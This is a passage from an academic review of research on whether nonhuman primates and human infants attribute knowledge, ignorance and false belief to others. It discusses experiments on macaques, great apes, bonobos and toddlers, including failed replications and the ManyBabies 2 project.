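The psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks made a similar point about infants: a subject that does this has learned something psychological about itself and then applied it to others. Not every attentive animal passes the test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs fail it, although they have a great deal of practice in reading human behaviour. Still, Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not rule out the line-of-sight account.

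### Macaque gaze and the prefrontal cortex

Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others’ False-Belief-Driven Actions*, tested anticipatory looking in eight Japanese macaques, using three films with much the same plot. In one, an actor wants a toy that looks like an apple. He sees it go into one of two boxes, then goes behind a curtain. While he is gone, an opponent moves the toy to the other box and then takes it away. The actor comes back, the boxes light up for a second, and the film stops. The monkeys tended to look first at the box where he had last seen the toy, and looked at it longer overall.

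The sample was small, with only eight monkeys, and each monkey watched several films. The bias also appeared when Hayashi and colleagues analysed only the first showing of each film, so the monkeys probably did not acquire it through repetition. Some monkeys also saw versions in which the actor watches the object move. In those versions, the monkeys' first looks only just favoured the correct box (p = 0.049), and their total looking time did not favour it.

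Hayashi and colleagues then reduced activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain that is active when people reason about other minds. In five monkeys, they used a virus to give neurons there a receptor that makes them less active when a particular drug is present. After the monkeys received the drug, their bias towards the false-belief box disappeared, although their eyes still followed moving objects and kept returning to the actor's hiding place. The bias remained when monkeys without the receptor received the drug, and when monkeys with the receptor were injected with salt water instead.

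A bias can be statistically significant in one condition and not in another even when the two barely differ, so the conditions need to be compared directly. For first looks, the comparison gave p = 0.036 in the four monkeys that received the drug both with and without the receptor, and p = 0.051 when Hayashi and colleagues pooled all the control conditions. For looking time, neither comparison was close to significant. The silencing probably affected the first look, but the evidence is much weaker than the word "abolish" in the paper's highlights suggests.

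It is also unclear what the silencing disrupted. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that it impairs the first look, at least when the false-belief box is not where the monkey itself last saw the object. But a monkey that had become worse at ignoring the most recent hiding place would show the same change, whether or not it had considered what the actor believed. The researchers call the behaviour "false-belief-attribution-like" and leave open whether monkeys represent beliefs or something simpler.

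### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Animals | Measure | Passed with false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* | Chimpanzees | Competition | No |
| Krachun and colleagues | Chimpanzees and bonobos | Competition | No |
| Marticorena and colleagues | Rhesus macaques | Looking time | No |
| Martin and Santos | Monkeys | Automatic belief representation | No |
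| Royka and colleagues | Rhesus macaques | Looking time | No |
| Krupenye and colleagues | Great apes | Anticipatory looking | Yes |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | Great apes | Helping | Yes |
| Kano and colleagues | Great apes | Anticipatory looking | Yes, in looking time but not first looks |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Japanese macaques | Anticipatory looking | Yes |

Success on false-belief tests varies more with the method than with the species. Macaques fail when researchers measure how long they look after a reach, but pass when the measure is where they look before it. Chimpanzees fail competitive tasks but pass tests that use films. If belief attribution had simply evolved in apes after their ancestors split from those of macaques, the results should differ mainly by species.

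Hayashi and colleagues offer three reasons why the earlier tests might have missed an ability that macaques have. A monkey might look for a long time when a person who has been fooled reaches into the wrong box, which would cancel out its surprise when a person reaches into the right one. The food might also interfere, since it is still in one of the boxes during the looking-time tests. Finally, the monkeys may have been bored, since the earlier experiments excluded more than half of them for lack of interest.

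Boredom is the least likely of these. In Royka and colleagues' first study, 148 monkeys completed the test and only 16 were excluded for inattention, yet the monkeys still failed. Interference from the food is more plausible. In all the experiments that apes and macaques passed, the subjects could succeed without setting aside their own knowledge of where the object was. In the films the object was gone, and in the helping task the correct response was to open the box that held it. In the macaque looking-time tests, by contrast, a monkey had to expect a person to reach for an empty box while knowing that the food was in the other one. But interference cannot be the whole explanation, because Krachun and colleagues' apes failed even though they did not know which container held the food.

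Perhaps apes can represent beliefs but only sometimes do. *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind*, by Horschler, Berke and colleagues, makes this idea more precise, although it concerns what primates understand about what others see, not false belief. They turned rival theories into computational models, from simple ones to ones that represent other minds much as humans do, and compared the models' predictions with published experimental results. An earlier version of the work, *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*, found that several competing theories could account for the animals' successes.

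The size of the effects helped distinguish between the theories. The most human-like models correctly predicted which option the animals would favour, but overestimated how strongly they would favour it. Models of intermediate complexity fitted best. The human-like models could also fit the data, but only if the animals were assumed to use these richer representations about a third of the time.

Suppose that apes attribute false beliefs on a third of occasions, a figure taken from experiments on seeing, and otherwise look at random. Nobody knows whether that figure applies to belief, but if it does, an ape would look first at the correct box two times in three. With 13 apes and one look each, as in Kano and colleagues' opaque group, the result would be significant only if at least 11 looked at the correct box, which would happen about one time in seven. An experiment of this size would therefore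 usually miss the ability, so one failure would be weak evidence that apes lack it. But small experiments also produce misleading successes, and those are more likely to attract attention.

### Something simpler than belief

Even if the apes track something about the man's mind, it might not be belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that humans have a minimal system from infancy for predicting what others will do, and that adults also have a more flexible system, which takes more effort to use, for representing beliefs themselves. As Kano and colleagues explain, the minimal system records whether an object has been in an agent's field of view, which Apperly and Butterfill call "encountering". It also records where the agent last encountered the object, which they call "registering". If the object moves while the agent is away, the registration stays the same, and the system predicts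 that she will search in the old place. This prediction is enough to pass every false-belief test in the table.

Tracking beliefs and tracking registrations should lead to different predictions when someone is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other. A man who has never seen it turned round watches it go into the left-hand box with only its red side facing him. The toy then crosses to the right-hand box with only its blue side facing him. He thinks there are two toys, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right, so if he wants the red toy, he will search on the left. A system that records only where he last encountered each object will wrongly predict that he searches on the right, because there is just one toy and he last saw it there. Kano and colleagues say that researchers need to test apes on other individuals'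 false beliefs about identity before anyone can tell whether apes represent beliefs or registrations.

Registrations, though, are almost as much of a problem as beliefs for the claim that primates attribute knowledge and not belief. When Kong moves the object, the man no longer knows where it is, but he keeps his registration of the old location and acts on it. An ape that predicts his search in this way is attributing to him a state that can be wrong, so the state is not knowledge, though it may be too inflexible to count as belief.

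### The case for belief attribution

Kano and Call (2021), in *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates*, used the films to challenge Phillips and colleagues' claim that primates attribute only knowledge. They think the claim needs reconsidering because apes and macaques both anticipate that an agent will go where he falsely believes an object to be. They propose that attributing knowledge and attributing belief are both old abilities. An ability shared by apes and macaques may go back to a common ancestor about 30 million years ago, according to the dates that Hayashi and colleagues give.

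In *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates*, Antilici and Mei (2026) re-examine the evidence that primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and argue that it fits better with primates attributing beliefs than not. They also argue that attributing beliefs would benefit these animals, and doubt that it is as demanding as others suppose. They do not consider the question settled, but recommend "cautious optimism" that our close relatives understand minds more as we do than researchers have assumed.

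The best support for their conclusion is Bloom and German's point that passing a false-belief task is more informative than failing one, so a few sound successes could outweigh a larger number of failures. But the argument depends on those successes being sound. The two strongest in apes come from studies with overlapping research teams and animals, and the one in macaques comes from eight monkeys.

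In the food competitions, a subordinate that registers only that a dominant is ignorant can hope that she will go to the wrong bag, but one that registers which bag she believes the fruit is behind can predict where she will go and take the fruit while she is busy there. This benefit could lead the ability to evolve, but it doesn't show that the ability did evolve, and chimpanzees seem not to use it in just the kind of competition where it would help.

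Some findings seem to show that attributing beliefs is slower and less automatic than attributing knowledge, which would support the natural assumption that representing a false belief takes more effort. Antilici argues elsewhere, in an abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, that these findings have other plausible explanations. If so, the supposed extra effort gives little reason to expect primates to do without belief attribution. It would still be unclear why chimpanzees that handle an ignorant rival so well do badly with a misinformed one.

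The dispute over apes is narrower than it first appears, because Phillips and colleagues themselves call the evidence on great apes mixed. That seems right, since the results from the films and the helping task conflict with those from the competitions. It is too early to cite apes as animals that attribute knowledge but never belief. The case is stronger for rhesus macaques. In large samples, they fail with an apparatus that lets them succeed when the agent is informed, and they seem to make no prediction at all about what a mistaken agent will do. The Japanese macaque result is a reason for doubt, but a small one until someone repeats the experiment.

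If Antilici and Mei are right about both apes and monkeys, Phillips and colleagues would lose their evolutionary evidence that the capacity to attribute knowledge is older than the capacity to attribute belief. They would not have to accept that attributing knowledge depends on attributing belief, since an animal could have both capacities and still judge that a rival knows where the fruit is without first working out what the rival believes. If chimpanzees track ignorance reliably but false belief only in some settings, that would fit this view quite well.

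## Ignorance: representing a gap, or having no representation

When a subordinate chimpanzee takes fruit that a dominant rival did not see being hidden, it may be representing the rival's ignorance, or it may have no representation of what the rival knows. Suppose it links a dominant to the fruit's location whenever the dominant has watched the hiding, and avoids fruit it has linked to a dominant. If the dominant was behind a closed door, the subordinate forms no link, so nothing keeps it away from the fruit. In that case, it represents something about a rival's mind only when the rival is informed.

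Most experiments that seem to show primates tracking ignorance compare an informed agent with an uninformed one, so a subject can pass by representing knowledge alone, ignorance alone, or both.

Phillips and colleagues treat knowledge and ignorance as a pair, but two commentators on their article doubt that being able to represent one means being able to represent the other. The simplest way to represent the woman's ignorance would be to represent her as knowing where the banana is and then negate that. Young children seem unable to negate representations in this way, and nonhuman primates are weak at it. Even an observer who can do it learns only that the woman can't be relied on to go to the right box. To predict what she will do, the observer also has to work out whether she will look for information first and how she will choose if she has to guess. The commentators cite evidence that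 young children find this hard, since they tend to attribute their own knowledge to ignorant people and don't expect someone who has no idea where an object is to search at random.

### Awareness relations

In 2016, Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that primates track other minds without representing ignorance or false belief. *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance*, by Daniel Horschler, Santos and Evan MacLean, sets out the proposal. An observer first represents some fact as true, for example that a lemon is in the left-hand box. If it sees that an agent has perceived this fact, it forms a link between the agent and the fact, called an awareness relation. While the link lasts, the observer expects the agent to act on the fact. If the lemon moves while the agent cannot see it, the link lapses, and the observer keeps no record of where the agent last saw the lemon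 or that the agent is now uninformed.

An awareness relation is meant to represent someone's mind and not just their behaviour, but it can only link an agent to what the observer takes to be true. It therefore cannot represent false beliefs or, it seems, egocentric ignorance.

The proposal helps explain an odd result from the chimpanzee competition with misinformed rivals. An experimenter hid good food in one of three buckets while both chimpanzees watched. While the competitor's view was blocked, the experimenter either moved the food to another bucket or lifted it and put it back. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then gamble on finding the good food or take a poorer but certain reward. Subjects gambled more often than in the control conditions, even when the food had only been lifted and the competitor was still right about where it was. This is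 what we would expect if any movement the competitor doesn't see breaks the link.

Primate deception also fits the proposal. Most studies suggest that primates avoid letting others find things out, but do not try to make them ignorant.

### Fruit that moves and comes back

Horschler, Santos and MacLean adapted the lifted-food scenario for a looking-time experiment with rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago. A man watched a plastic lemon slide into one of two boxes, then raised a panel that blocked his view. For half the monkeys, the lemon slid out of the box and straight back in. For the other half, the box flipped open and shut without moving the lemon. The monkeys saw the lemon for about two seconds in both conditions. The man then lowered the panel and reached into one of the boxes.

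If moving the lemon breaks the man's awareness relation to it, the monkeys should then have no expectation about where he will reach. They should still expect him to reach correctly if only the box has moved, because the relation is between him and the lemon.

| Experiment | What happened out of the man's sight | Mean looking time, wrong reach | Mean looking time, correct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
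| First (144 monkeys) | Lemon left its box and returned | 3.54 s | 3.64 s |
| First (144 monkeys) | Box opened and closed | 3.19 s | 2.32 s |
| Second (199 monkeys) | Apple left its box and returned | 3.63 s | 3.62 s |
| Second (199 monkeys) | Box opened and closed | 3.65 s | 2.36 s |

The results matched both predictions, but a direct comparison of the two conditions in the first experiment found no significant difference (p = 0.32). The movements also went in opposite directions, with the lemon moving towards the man, who sat in the middle, and the box opening away from him. The lemon's movement may have reminded the monkeys that he couldn't see. The second experiment reversed the directions and used more monkeys, and this time the conditions differed (p = 0.04).

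Horschler, Santos and MacLean conclude that monkeys do not represent others as knowing or ignorant. They argue that the man knew where the fruit was in every condition, so a monkey that attributed knowledge to him should have expected a correct reach each time. This assumes that he still knew after the fruit had moved. On Phillips and colleagues' view, he was then right only by luck, so a monkey that attributes knowledge in their sense should also stop expecting him to succeed. If it then represented him as ignorant, it might expect him to try either box and would look equally long at both reaches. The equal looking times therefore fit attributed ignorance as well as they fit a lapsed link.

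A later finding is harder to explain in this way. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2021), in *How do non-human primates represent others' awareness of where objects are hidden?*, studied when monkeys' representations of an agent's awareness break down. Geometric changes that the agent did not see disrupted the monkeys' expectations more than other changes did. Hardly anyone would say that a person who saw an object go into a box stops knowing where it is when it changes shape inside. So a monkey that stops expecting the person to find the object is probably not judging that the person is right by luck.

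### No prediction, or several

A monkey that looks equally long at two reaches may expect either one, or it may expect nothing. To tell these possibilities apart, Royka and colleagues included a third box, which never held the apple, in the three macaque studies whose false-belief results appear in the previous section. A reach into that box should surprise a monkey that thinks the man might search either of the places where the apple has been, but not a monkey with no expectation.

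In the first study, a small wall separated the third box from the other two. The monkeys did not look longer when the man reached into it than when he reached into either of the others. But he had stared at that box while the apple moved, so the monkeys might have thought it interested him. In the second study, he watched the third box open to show that it was empty. A panel then hid him completely while the apple moved. The monkeys still showed no surprise when he reached into the empty box.

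In the third study, where the man watched every movement, the monkeys looked longer when he reached into the third box or the box the apple had just left. This makes it unlikely that the 2019 results occurred because a moving apple is so interesting that it hides any effect of the reach.

This is better evidence against attributed ignorance than the returning lemon. Someone who does not know where the apple is can still know that one box is empty, and an observer that represented him as ignorant about the apple should have ruled that box out. The evidence is not conclusive, because it consists of failures to find a difference, contrasted with a success in a separate study. In the second study, the groups' looking times had also begun to differ before the test started.

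The result is also hard to explain with awareness relations. Nothing happened to the third box after the man saw that it was empty, so the monkeys' link between him and that fact should have survived, just as their link between him and the lemon survived when only the box moved. Royka and colleagues suggest that the apple's movement made the monkeys drop everything they had represented about what he knew. That would be a much wider loss than the earlier experiments implied. Alternatively, monkeys may link agents to objects but not to the absence of objects, in which case they never linked the man to the fact that the box was empty.

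Royka and colleagues point out that having no expectation about what someone will do can be better than having a wrong one. Children under four often predict that a person who is mistaken about where an object is will search where it really is. A monkey that made the same mistake about a rival would be worse off than one that made no prediction and went on watching.

This account does not fit the results in which apes and macaques looked in anticipation to the place where a mistaken actor would search. Royka and colleagues suggest that some representations may direct an animal's gaze without being predictions. This would reconcile the results, but accepting it requires an independent way to tell whether a look reflects a prediction.

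### Three bonobos and an uninformed partner

The experiments so far test what an animal expects of an uninformed agent. Townrow and Krupenye asked whether an animal will do something about the agent's lack of information. They argue that it can only do this if it represents the ignorance it is trying to remedy. Some earlier evidence came from wild chimpanzees, which give more alarm calls about a snake when nearby groupmates are unaware of it. But those chimpanzees might have been reacting to their groupmates' behavior, or calling because they were agitated.

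In the experiment, three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each sat across a table from a human partner while a second person hid food under one of three cups. In the practice sessions, the partner watched the hiding and then always uncovered the food, so the bonobo had no need to point. In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups during the hiding. It had a window on some trials and was opaque on others. After the second person removed the barrier, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this whether or not he had seen the hiding, so the bonobos could not tell the two cases apart by how he behaved afterwards.

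Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not seen the food being hidden (p = 0.004), and the bonobos pointed sooner. Their pointing was usually accurate. In a separate check, Nyota pointed more for an uninformed partner than when nobody was there, which suggests he was not just reaching for the food.

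Townrow and Krupenye considered whether bonobos point by default and hold back only when they detect that a partner is informed. They rejected this explanation because the bonobos rarely pointed in the practice trials. That does not seem to rule it out, because the partner had seen the hiding in those trials too, so a bonobo that holds back whenever its partner is informed would also have rarely pointed.

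Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, argue that a bonobo could pass without any representation of its partner's mind. They imagine that a witch has chained you to a dungeon wall and left the key outside a window. If a stranger walked past, you would bang on the window and point at the key even with no idea what the stranger knew, because pointing makes the stranger more likely to pick it up. A bonobo that wants the food could reason in the same way. When it has represented its partner as aware of the food, it expects him to uncover the food and doesn't need to point. Otherwise, it has no idea what he will do, so it points to improve its chances. A bonobo that represents him as ignorant would also point to improve its chances, because it expects him to choose a cup at random.

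Apes do seem to point mainly for their own benefit. In *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, apes pointed out a hidden tool to a person who needed it to get food for them, but did not do so reliably when the person would keep the food. This fits Royka and Santos's explanation. It does not rule out that apes attribute ignorance to the person, because a selfish animal could also use what it had noticed about its partner.

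Tibor Tauzin raises a different problem in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*. In the practice sessions, the bonobos had learned that an informed partner would give them the food whether or not they pointed, and this was largely true in the trials with the window too. On the trials with the opaque barrier, a bonobo that did not point got the food only about a third of the time. Perhaps the bonobos learned when pointing helped them get food. Townrow and Krupenye report that they found no evidence of learning in the experiment, which weakens this explanation. But the bonobos may also have learned from earlier interactions with people that pointing tends to bring rewards, and pointed here except where they had learned in practice that it was unnecessary.

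In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) argue that the bonobos may have made a kind of prediction, that their partner was unlikely to find the food unaided. They also argue that several studies now suggest apes track false beliefs, so it would not be very surprising if apes tracked ignorance too. They accept that their experiment alone cannot rule out Royka and Santos's reading. Their first argument does little to rule it out either, since a bonobo with no idea what its partner would do would also have reason to point. Their second depends on the false-belief results, which researchers still dispute.

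They also suggest that both sides could be right about different animals. Monkeys might form only awareness relations, while apes track ignorance and simple beliefs. The macaque experiments fit this well, but some chimpanzees behaved much like the monkeys, treating a competitor as uninformed after the food had merely been lifted.

### What to expect of someone who does not know

Both sides agree that experiments need to test for positive predictions: an animal that represents ignorance should expect an ignorant agent to take some actions and be surprised by others. Royka and Santos suggest that the animal might expect the agent to look for information, or might be surprised if an agent with no way of knowing which of fifty hiding places held a reward chose the right one first.

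Surprise at an agent's lucky find may not show whether an observer represents his ignorance or has no representation of his mind. Royka and Santos illustrate the second case by treating all of the agent's possible actions as equally likely. Such an observer would also think him unlikely to find the one right place out of fifty, and might be just as surprised when he did. Information-seeking is the better test, because only an observer that represents the agent as lacking something has a reason to expect him to peek into the boxes before he reaches.

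An experiment with human infants shows that the details of the test matter. Bálint Varga and Ágnes Melinda Kovács, of Central European University, showed fourteen-month-olds a cartoon character who preferred a duck to a fish. The two animals hid in separate boxes, and the character took a detour to climb a platform and peek inside. The university's *Babies Know How You Should Handle Uncertainty* reports that the infants looked longer at this detour when the character had watched the animals hide than when he had not. Varga and Kovács conclude that infants expect people to seek information when they are uncertain.

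But an infant that represented only knowledge would do the same. It would be surprised when the informed character took a detour, because it would expect him to go straight to the duck. The uninformed character's detour wouldn't surprise it, because it would have no expectation about what he would do.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A duck hid in one of three boxes, and the character could climb either of two platforms that were equally easy to reach. One platform let him see into two of the boxes, and the other let him see only into the third. Infants looked longer when he chose the platform that showed him less. An observer with no expectations about an uninformed agent would have no reason to look longer at either choice. Infants might simply expect people to go where they can see more, but even that is a positive prediction of a kind nobody has yet found in monkeys.

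It is less clear what the infants represent when they make this prediction. Varga (2024), in *Intuiting Informavores*, tested whether children interpret an uncertain person's behaviour by attributing to that person a set of possibilities, such as that the duck may be in this box or that one. The results suggested that four-year-olds might do this, but were inconclusive for infants.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either of Royka and Santos's predictions in apes or monkeys. The two-platform cartoon would be a natural test for great apes, which have already shown that they will watch films about people searching for things.

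## False belief in infants and young children

Researchers can ask children whether somebody knows something or where somebody thinks an object is, but with apes they can only infer the answers from behaviour. Most children can say who knows something at three, but most do not pass false-belief questions until four or later. Phillips and colleagues cite this order as some of their main evidence that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. Since 2005, however, several experiments have seemed to show infants attributing false beliefs. If these experiments are sound, children who fail the questions at three may already have the concept of belief.

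### Asking children

In a typical knowledge test, an experimenter either shows or does not show an agent what is inside a closed container, then asks the child whether the agent knows what is in it. The usual test of false belief is a story like the one about Sally and Anne. Henry Wellman and colleagues' 2001 meta-analysis of false-belief studies is usually cited for the later age at which children pass these tests.

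Ages from different studies are hard to compare because the stories and the children differ, so in 2004 Wellman and David Liu gave the same children a set of short tasks to find the order in which children learn to pass them. Most children passed the knowledge task before the false-belief task. Other researchers later found the same order in deaf children, autistic children and children from non-Western cultures, so it is unlikely to be a by-product of how Western parents talk about minds. Phillips and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which autistic people's gaze differed from other people's when an agent had a false belief, but not when the agent knew the facts.

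The order seems real, at least for these two tasks. In Poulin-Dubois's *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (2025), false belief comes last in a longer progression that starts with basic desires. Researchers disagree about why it comes so late.

### "Know" and "think"

Toddlers use the word "know" before they use "think". According to Phillips and colleagues, they use it to admit that they don't know something and to get the information from people who do. Preschoolers also understand how certain speakers are when they say "know" before they understand the same about "think".

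Young children tend to deny that someone "thinks" something when the belief is false, as if the question were about what the person knows. Suppose a child knows that Sally's chocolate has been moved from the basket to the box, but Sally doesn't. When an adult asks whether Sally thinks it is in the basket, the child will often say no.

Early use of "know" is weak evidence by itself, since a toddler may say "I don't know" as a set phrase, without considering anyone's mind. The mistakes are better evidence, but Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a contrary study by Rachel Dudley and colleagues. Dudley has also studied how children discover that "know" is factive, meaning that only true things can be known. If children have to discover this, some must use the word for a while before they understand the feature that most clearly separates knowledge from belief.

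Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports a test that relied on where children looked rather than what they said, with 199 children at 27 months and 131 at 36 months. Two cartoon characters each indicated a different box, and a narrator said that one "knows" the object is in the box they indicated and the other "thinks" it is in theirs. At both ages, the children preferred to look at the knower's box before the narrator asked where the object was. After the question, they preferred the other box, but this preference was weaker.

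Zimmer concludes that two-year-olds already distinguish "thinks" from "knows" by how certain the speaker is. That seems plausible, although nobody has explained the switch. But a child could make this distinction without understanding that "knows" is factive, meaning that what someone knows must be true. The child could take "thinks" to mean a hesitant belief and "knows" a confident one, and so use the idea of belief for both.

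### Four experiments with infants

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed 56 fifteen-month-olds a woman who hid a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into a box that did not match her belief about where the toy was, even when the toy was in that box.

David Buttelmann and colleagues (2009) devised the helping test that researchers later gave to apes. Eighteen-month-olds helped a man differently depending on whether he had seen a toy being moved from one box to another. Ágnes Kovács and colleagues (2010) showed seven-month-olds films in which a ball rolled behind a screen or away from it while a character was watching or absent. How long the infants looked at the final scene depended partly on where the character should have believed the ball was, even though the character never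 acted on that belief.

The fourth experiment, by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007), became a model for the films that researchers later showed to apes. A woman stands behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In practice trials, she watches a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes and, after a light and a sound, reaches through the window above that box. In the test, she turns away and the puppet removes the ball from the scene. If she has already seen the ball move from the left-hand box to the right-hand one, she should search on the right, but if she missed that move, she should search on the left. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 two-year-olds and analysed the 20 who had looked at the correct window in the last practice trial. Of these, 17 looked first at the window that matched the woman's false belief.

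### Failed replications

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original authors, reported the closest repetition of that experiment in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They showed almost the same films to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and 90 remained after exclusions for inattention and other problems. Only 49 of the 90 (54%) looked to the correct side in the last practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was, which is about what guessing would produce. Of those 49, 22 looked first to the correct side in the false-belief test, also no better than guessing.

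The practice trial matters more than the test. If two-year-olds do not predict what an informed woman will do, their failure to predict what a mistaken one will do shows nothing about whether they attribute false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiment can no longer support the claim that infants attribute false beliefs, but they make no claim about whether infants do.

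Other replication attempts have also had poor results. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* (2015), only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the place that matched an actor's false belief. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies in 2018 and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. Kovács and colleagues also reported that adults track others' beliefs automatically, but the effect disappeared once researchers corrected the timing of an attention check.

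Some evidence suggests that toddlers do attribute false beliefs. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that fifteen-month-olds watched a character try to get one of two toys, which were in separate boxes. While the character was away, the toys were swapped. Two onlookers then each opened a box. When the onlookers had seen the swap, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. When the onlookers had not seen it, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's original box, as though crediting her with good intentions and a false belief. A toddler who registered only that the onlookers were ignorant would have no reason to prefer either. But toddlers' preferences between characters are a fragile measure. In another large project, 37 laboratories used a method that had once shown infants preferring helpful characters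 to unhelpful ones, and the results did not support that preference.

Lindsey Powell and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the tasks that replicate are those a child can pass by telling knowledge from ignorance, and that the tasks that fail to replicate require the child to attribute beliefs. This would support Phillips and colleagues' account. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) tested a similar idea with three-year-olds, using a task in which children move a mat to where they expect a character to arrive. In an earlier study with this task, children as a group had distinguished true from false beliefs, but 24 of the 47 moved the mat to the box that held the object in both cases. The new study again found a difference between true and false belief. It also added a character who was ignorant rather than mistaken, and the children mostly treated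 that character like the mistaken one. They may have followed a rule that whoever has seen something knows it, without working out what anyone believed.

### ManyBabies 2

If Powell and colleagues are right, toddlers should at least distinguish an agent who knows from one who does not. ManyBabies 2, an international project that included researchers from both sides of the dispute, tested this before going on to false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

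In their cartoons, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In four practice trials, the bear comes out on the side where the mouse is hiding. In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches this move or stands outside a door with its back turned until it is over. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while an eye tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer watches. The table shows roughly what share of viewers' looking time at the two exits went to the one near the mouse.

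| | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers predicted, and even seemed to expect the ignorant bear to go to the wrong side. The toddlers did the reverse, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know where the mouse was. Their looking times were about 21 times more likely under a model in which the two conditions differ than under one in which they do not, but for first looks the factor was only 2.4. Neither the toddlers' age nor their performance in the practice trials explained the pattern.

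Schuwerk and colleagues suggest several post hoc explanations. The toddlers may have found it hard to follow two animals at once, since they looked back and forth between bear and mouse less than adults did. They may have been bored when the bear saw everything, because this resembled the practice trials. Or their reasoning may have been more complex than expected, and they watched the mouse's side because they thought the mouse would give the bear a hint. The researchers plan simpler versions of the task, and a follow-up project is using measures taken after an event instead of before it.

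These results do not support the view that toddlers spontaneously attribute beliefs. They also fail to show toddlers tracking knowledge, an ability Phillips and colleagues regard as uncontroversial from six months. The infant experiments behind that claim mostly used other methods, so one puzzling result does not overturn them, but none has been tested on this scale. Because the method used here did not detect the supposedly easier ability, toddlers' failures with false belief are weak evidence that they cannot attribute beliefs.

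McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, look back on ten years of such projects and list this one among those with null or reversed results. They had hoped that larger samples would solve most measurement problems, but these samples instead made it clearer how little anyone knows about what a long look means.

### Conflict with the child's own view

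The strongest evidence that children attribute knowledge before belief is therefore still what preschoolers say. But the false-belief question may be harder mainly because the child's own view supplies a competing answer, not because it is about belief. A child who knows that the chocolate is in the box has to say that someone else thinks it is in the basket. When an adult asks her whether someone who has not looked in a drawer knows what is inside, she may know the contents herself, but they are not a possible answer. Eliane Deschrijver raised a similar objection in a commentary on Phillips and colleagues. Perhaps children can attribute both knowledge and belief by age three, and at four they gain the ability to handle two conflicting views.

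Phillips and colleagues could reply that the conflict follows from the difference between knowledge and belief. Knowledge is factive, so a child who thinks someone knows something must agree with that person about it, but she can disagree with what she thinks someone believes. However, the beliefs she attributes need not conflict with what she knows, and she can also attribute a belief when she does not know the truth herself.

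Wellman and Liu's scale includes a task of this sort, called "diverse beliefs". The child guesses which of two places a cat is hiding in. The experimenter says that a girl called Linda thinks it is in the other place, and asks where Linda will look. Nobody tells the child where the cat really is. American children tended to pass this task before the knowledge task, while children in China and Iran tended to do the reverse. So the steady order that Phillips and colleagues rely on holds between knowledge and *false* belief, but the order between knowledge and belief in general varies with culture.

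This does not show that American children understand belief before knowledge. In the belief task, the experimenter tells the child what Linda thinks, so the child can succeed by repeating the place the experimenter just named. In the knowledge task, the child has to work out the answer from whether someone looked. A fairer comparison would make the child infer both states from the same events, with the truth hidden from the child in both tasks.

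Some researchers have looked for a conflict in infants between their own perspective and another person's. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* (2022) divided infants of about eighteen months by whether they recognised themselves in a mirror. The researchers reasoned that if an infant has a sense of its own perspective, that perspective can conflict with another person's. When a false-belief film made the infants' own view hard to ignore, the pupils of those who recognised themselves widened more than those of the other infants, a sign that they were dealing with a conflict.

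Younger infants may not yet have a view of their own that interferes with tracking someone else's belief. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) reports that nine-month-olds misremembered an object's location when an agent had a false belief about it, while eighteen-month-olds remembered it correctly whatever the agent believed. This could explain why children might pass false-belief tests as infants but fail them at three, when their own view would interfere.

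It would not show that the infants attribute beliefs. If a nine-month-old comes to remember the toy as being where the agent last saw it, the infant itself has a false belief. The infant can then predict that the agent will search where the infant thinks the toy is, without representing anyone's mind.

### Pretence and "prelief"

A different challenge to Phillips and colleagues' framework is that, in some cases, something like belief seems to develop before knowledge. Sobel (2021) describes several such cases in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, to understand the framework better and not necessarily to refute it.

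Josef Perner and colleagues proposed in 1994 that young children start with a single notion, "prelief", that covers both pretending and believing falsely. Suppose a woman holds a banana to her ear and talks into it. A child with this notion understands that she is treating the banana as a telephone, but cannot tell whether she is pretending or mistaken. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2015) also group false belief with pretence, as "counterfactual" states, and put knowledge and ignorance in another category. They do not mean that infants confuse false belief with pretence.

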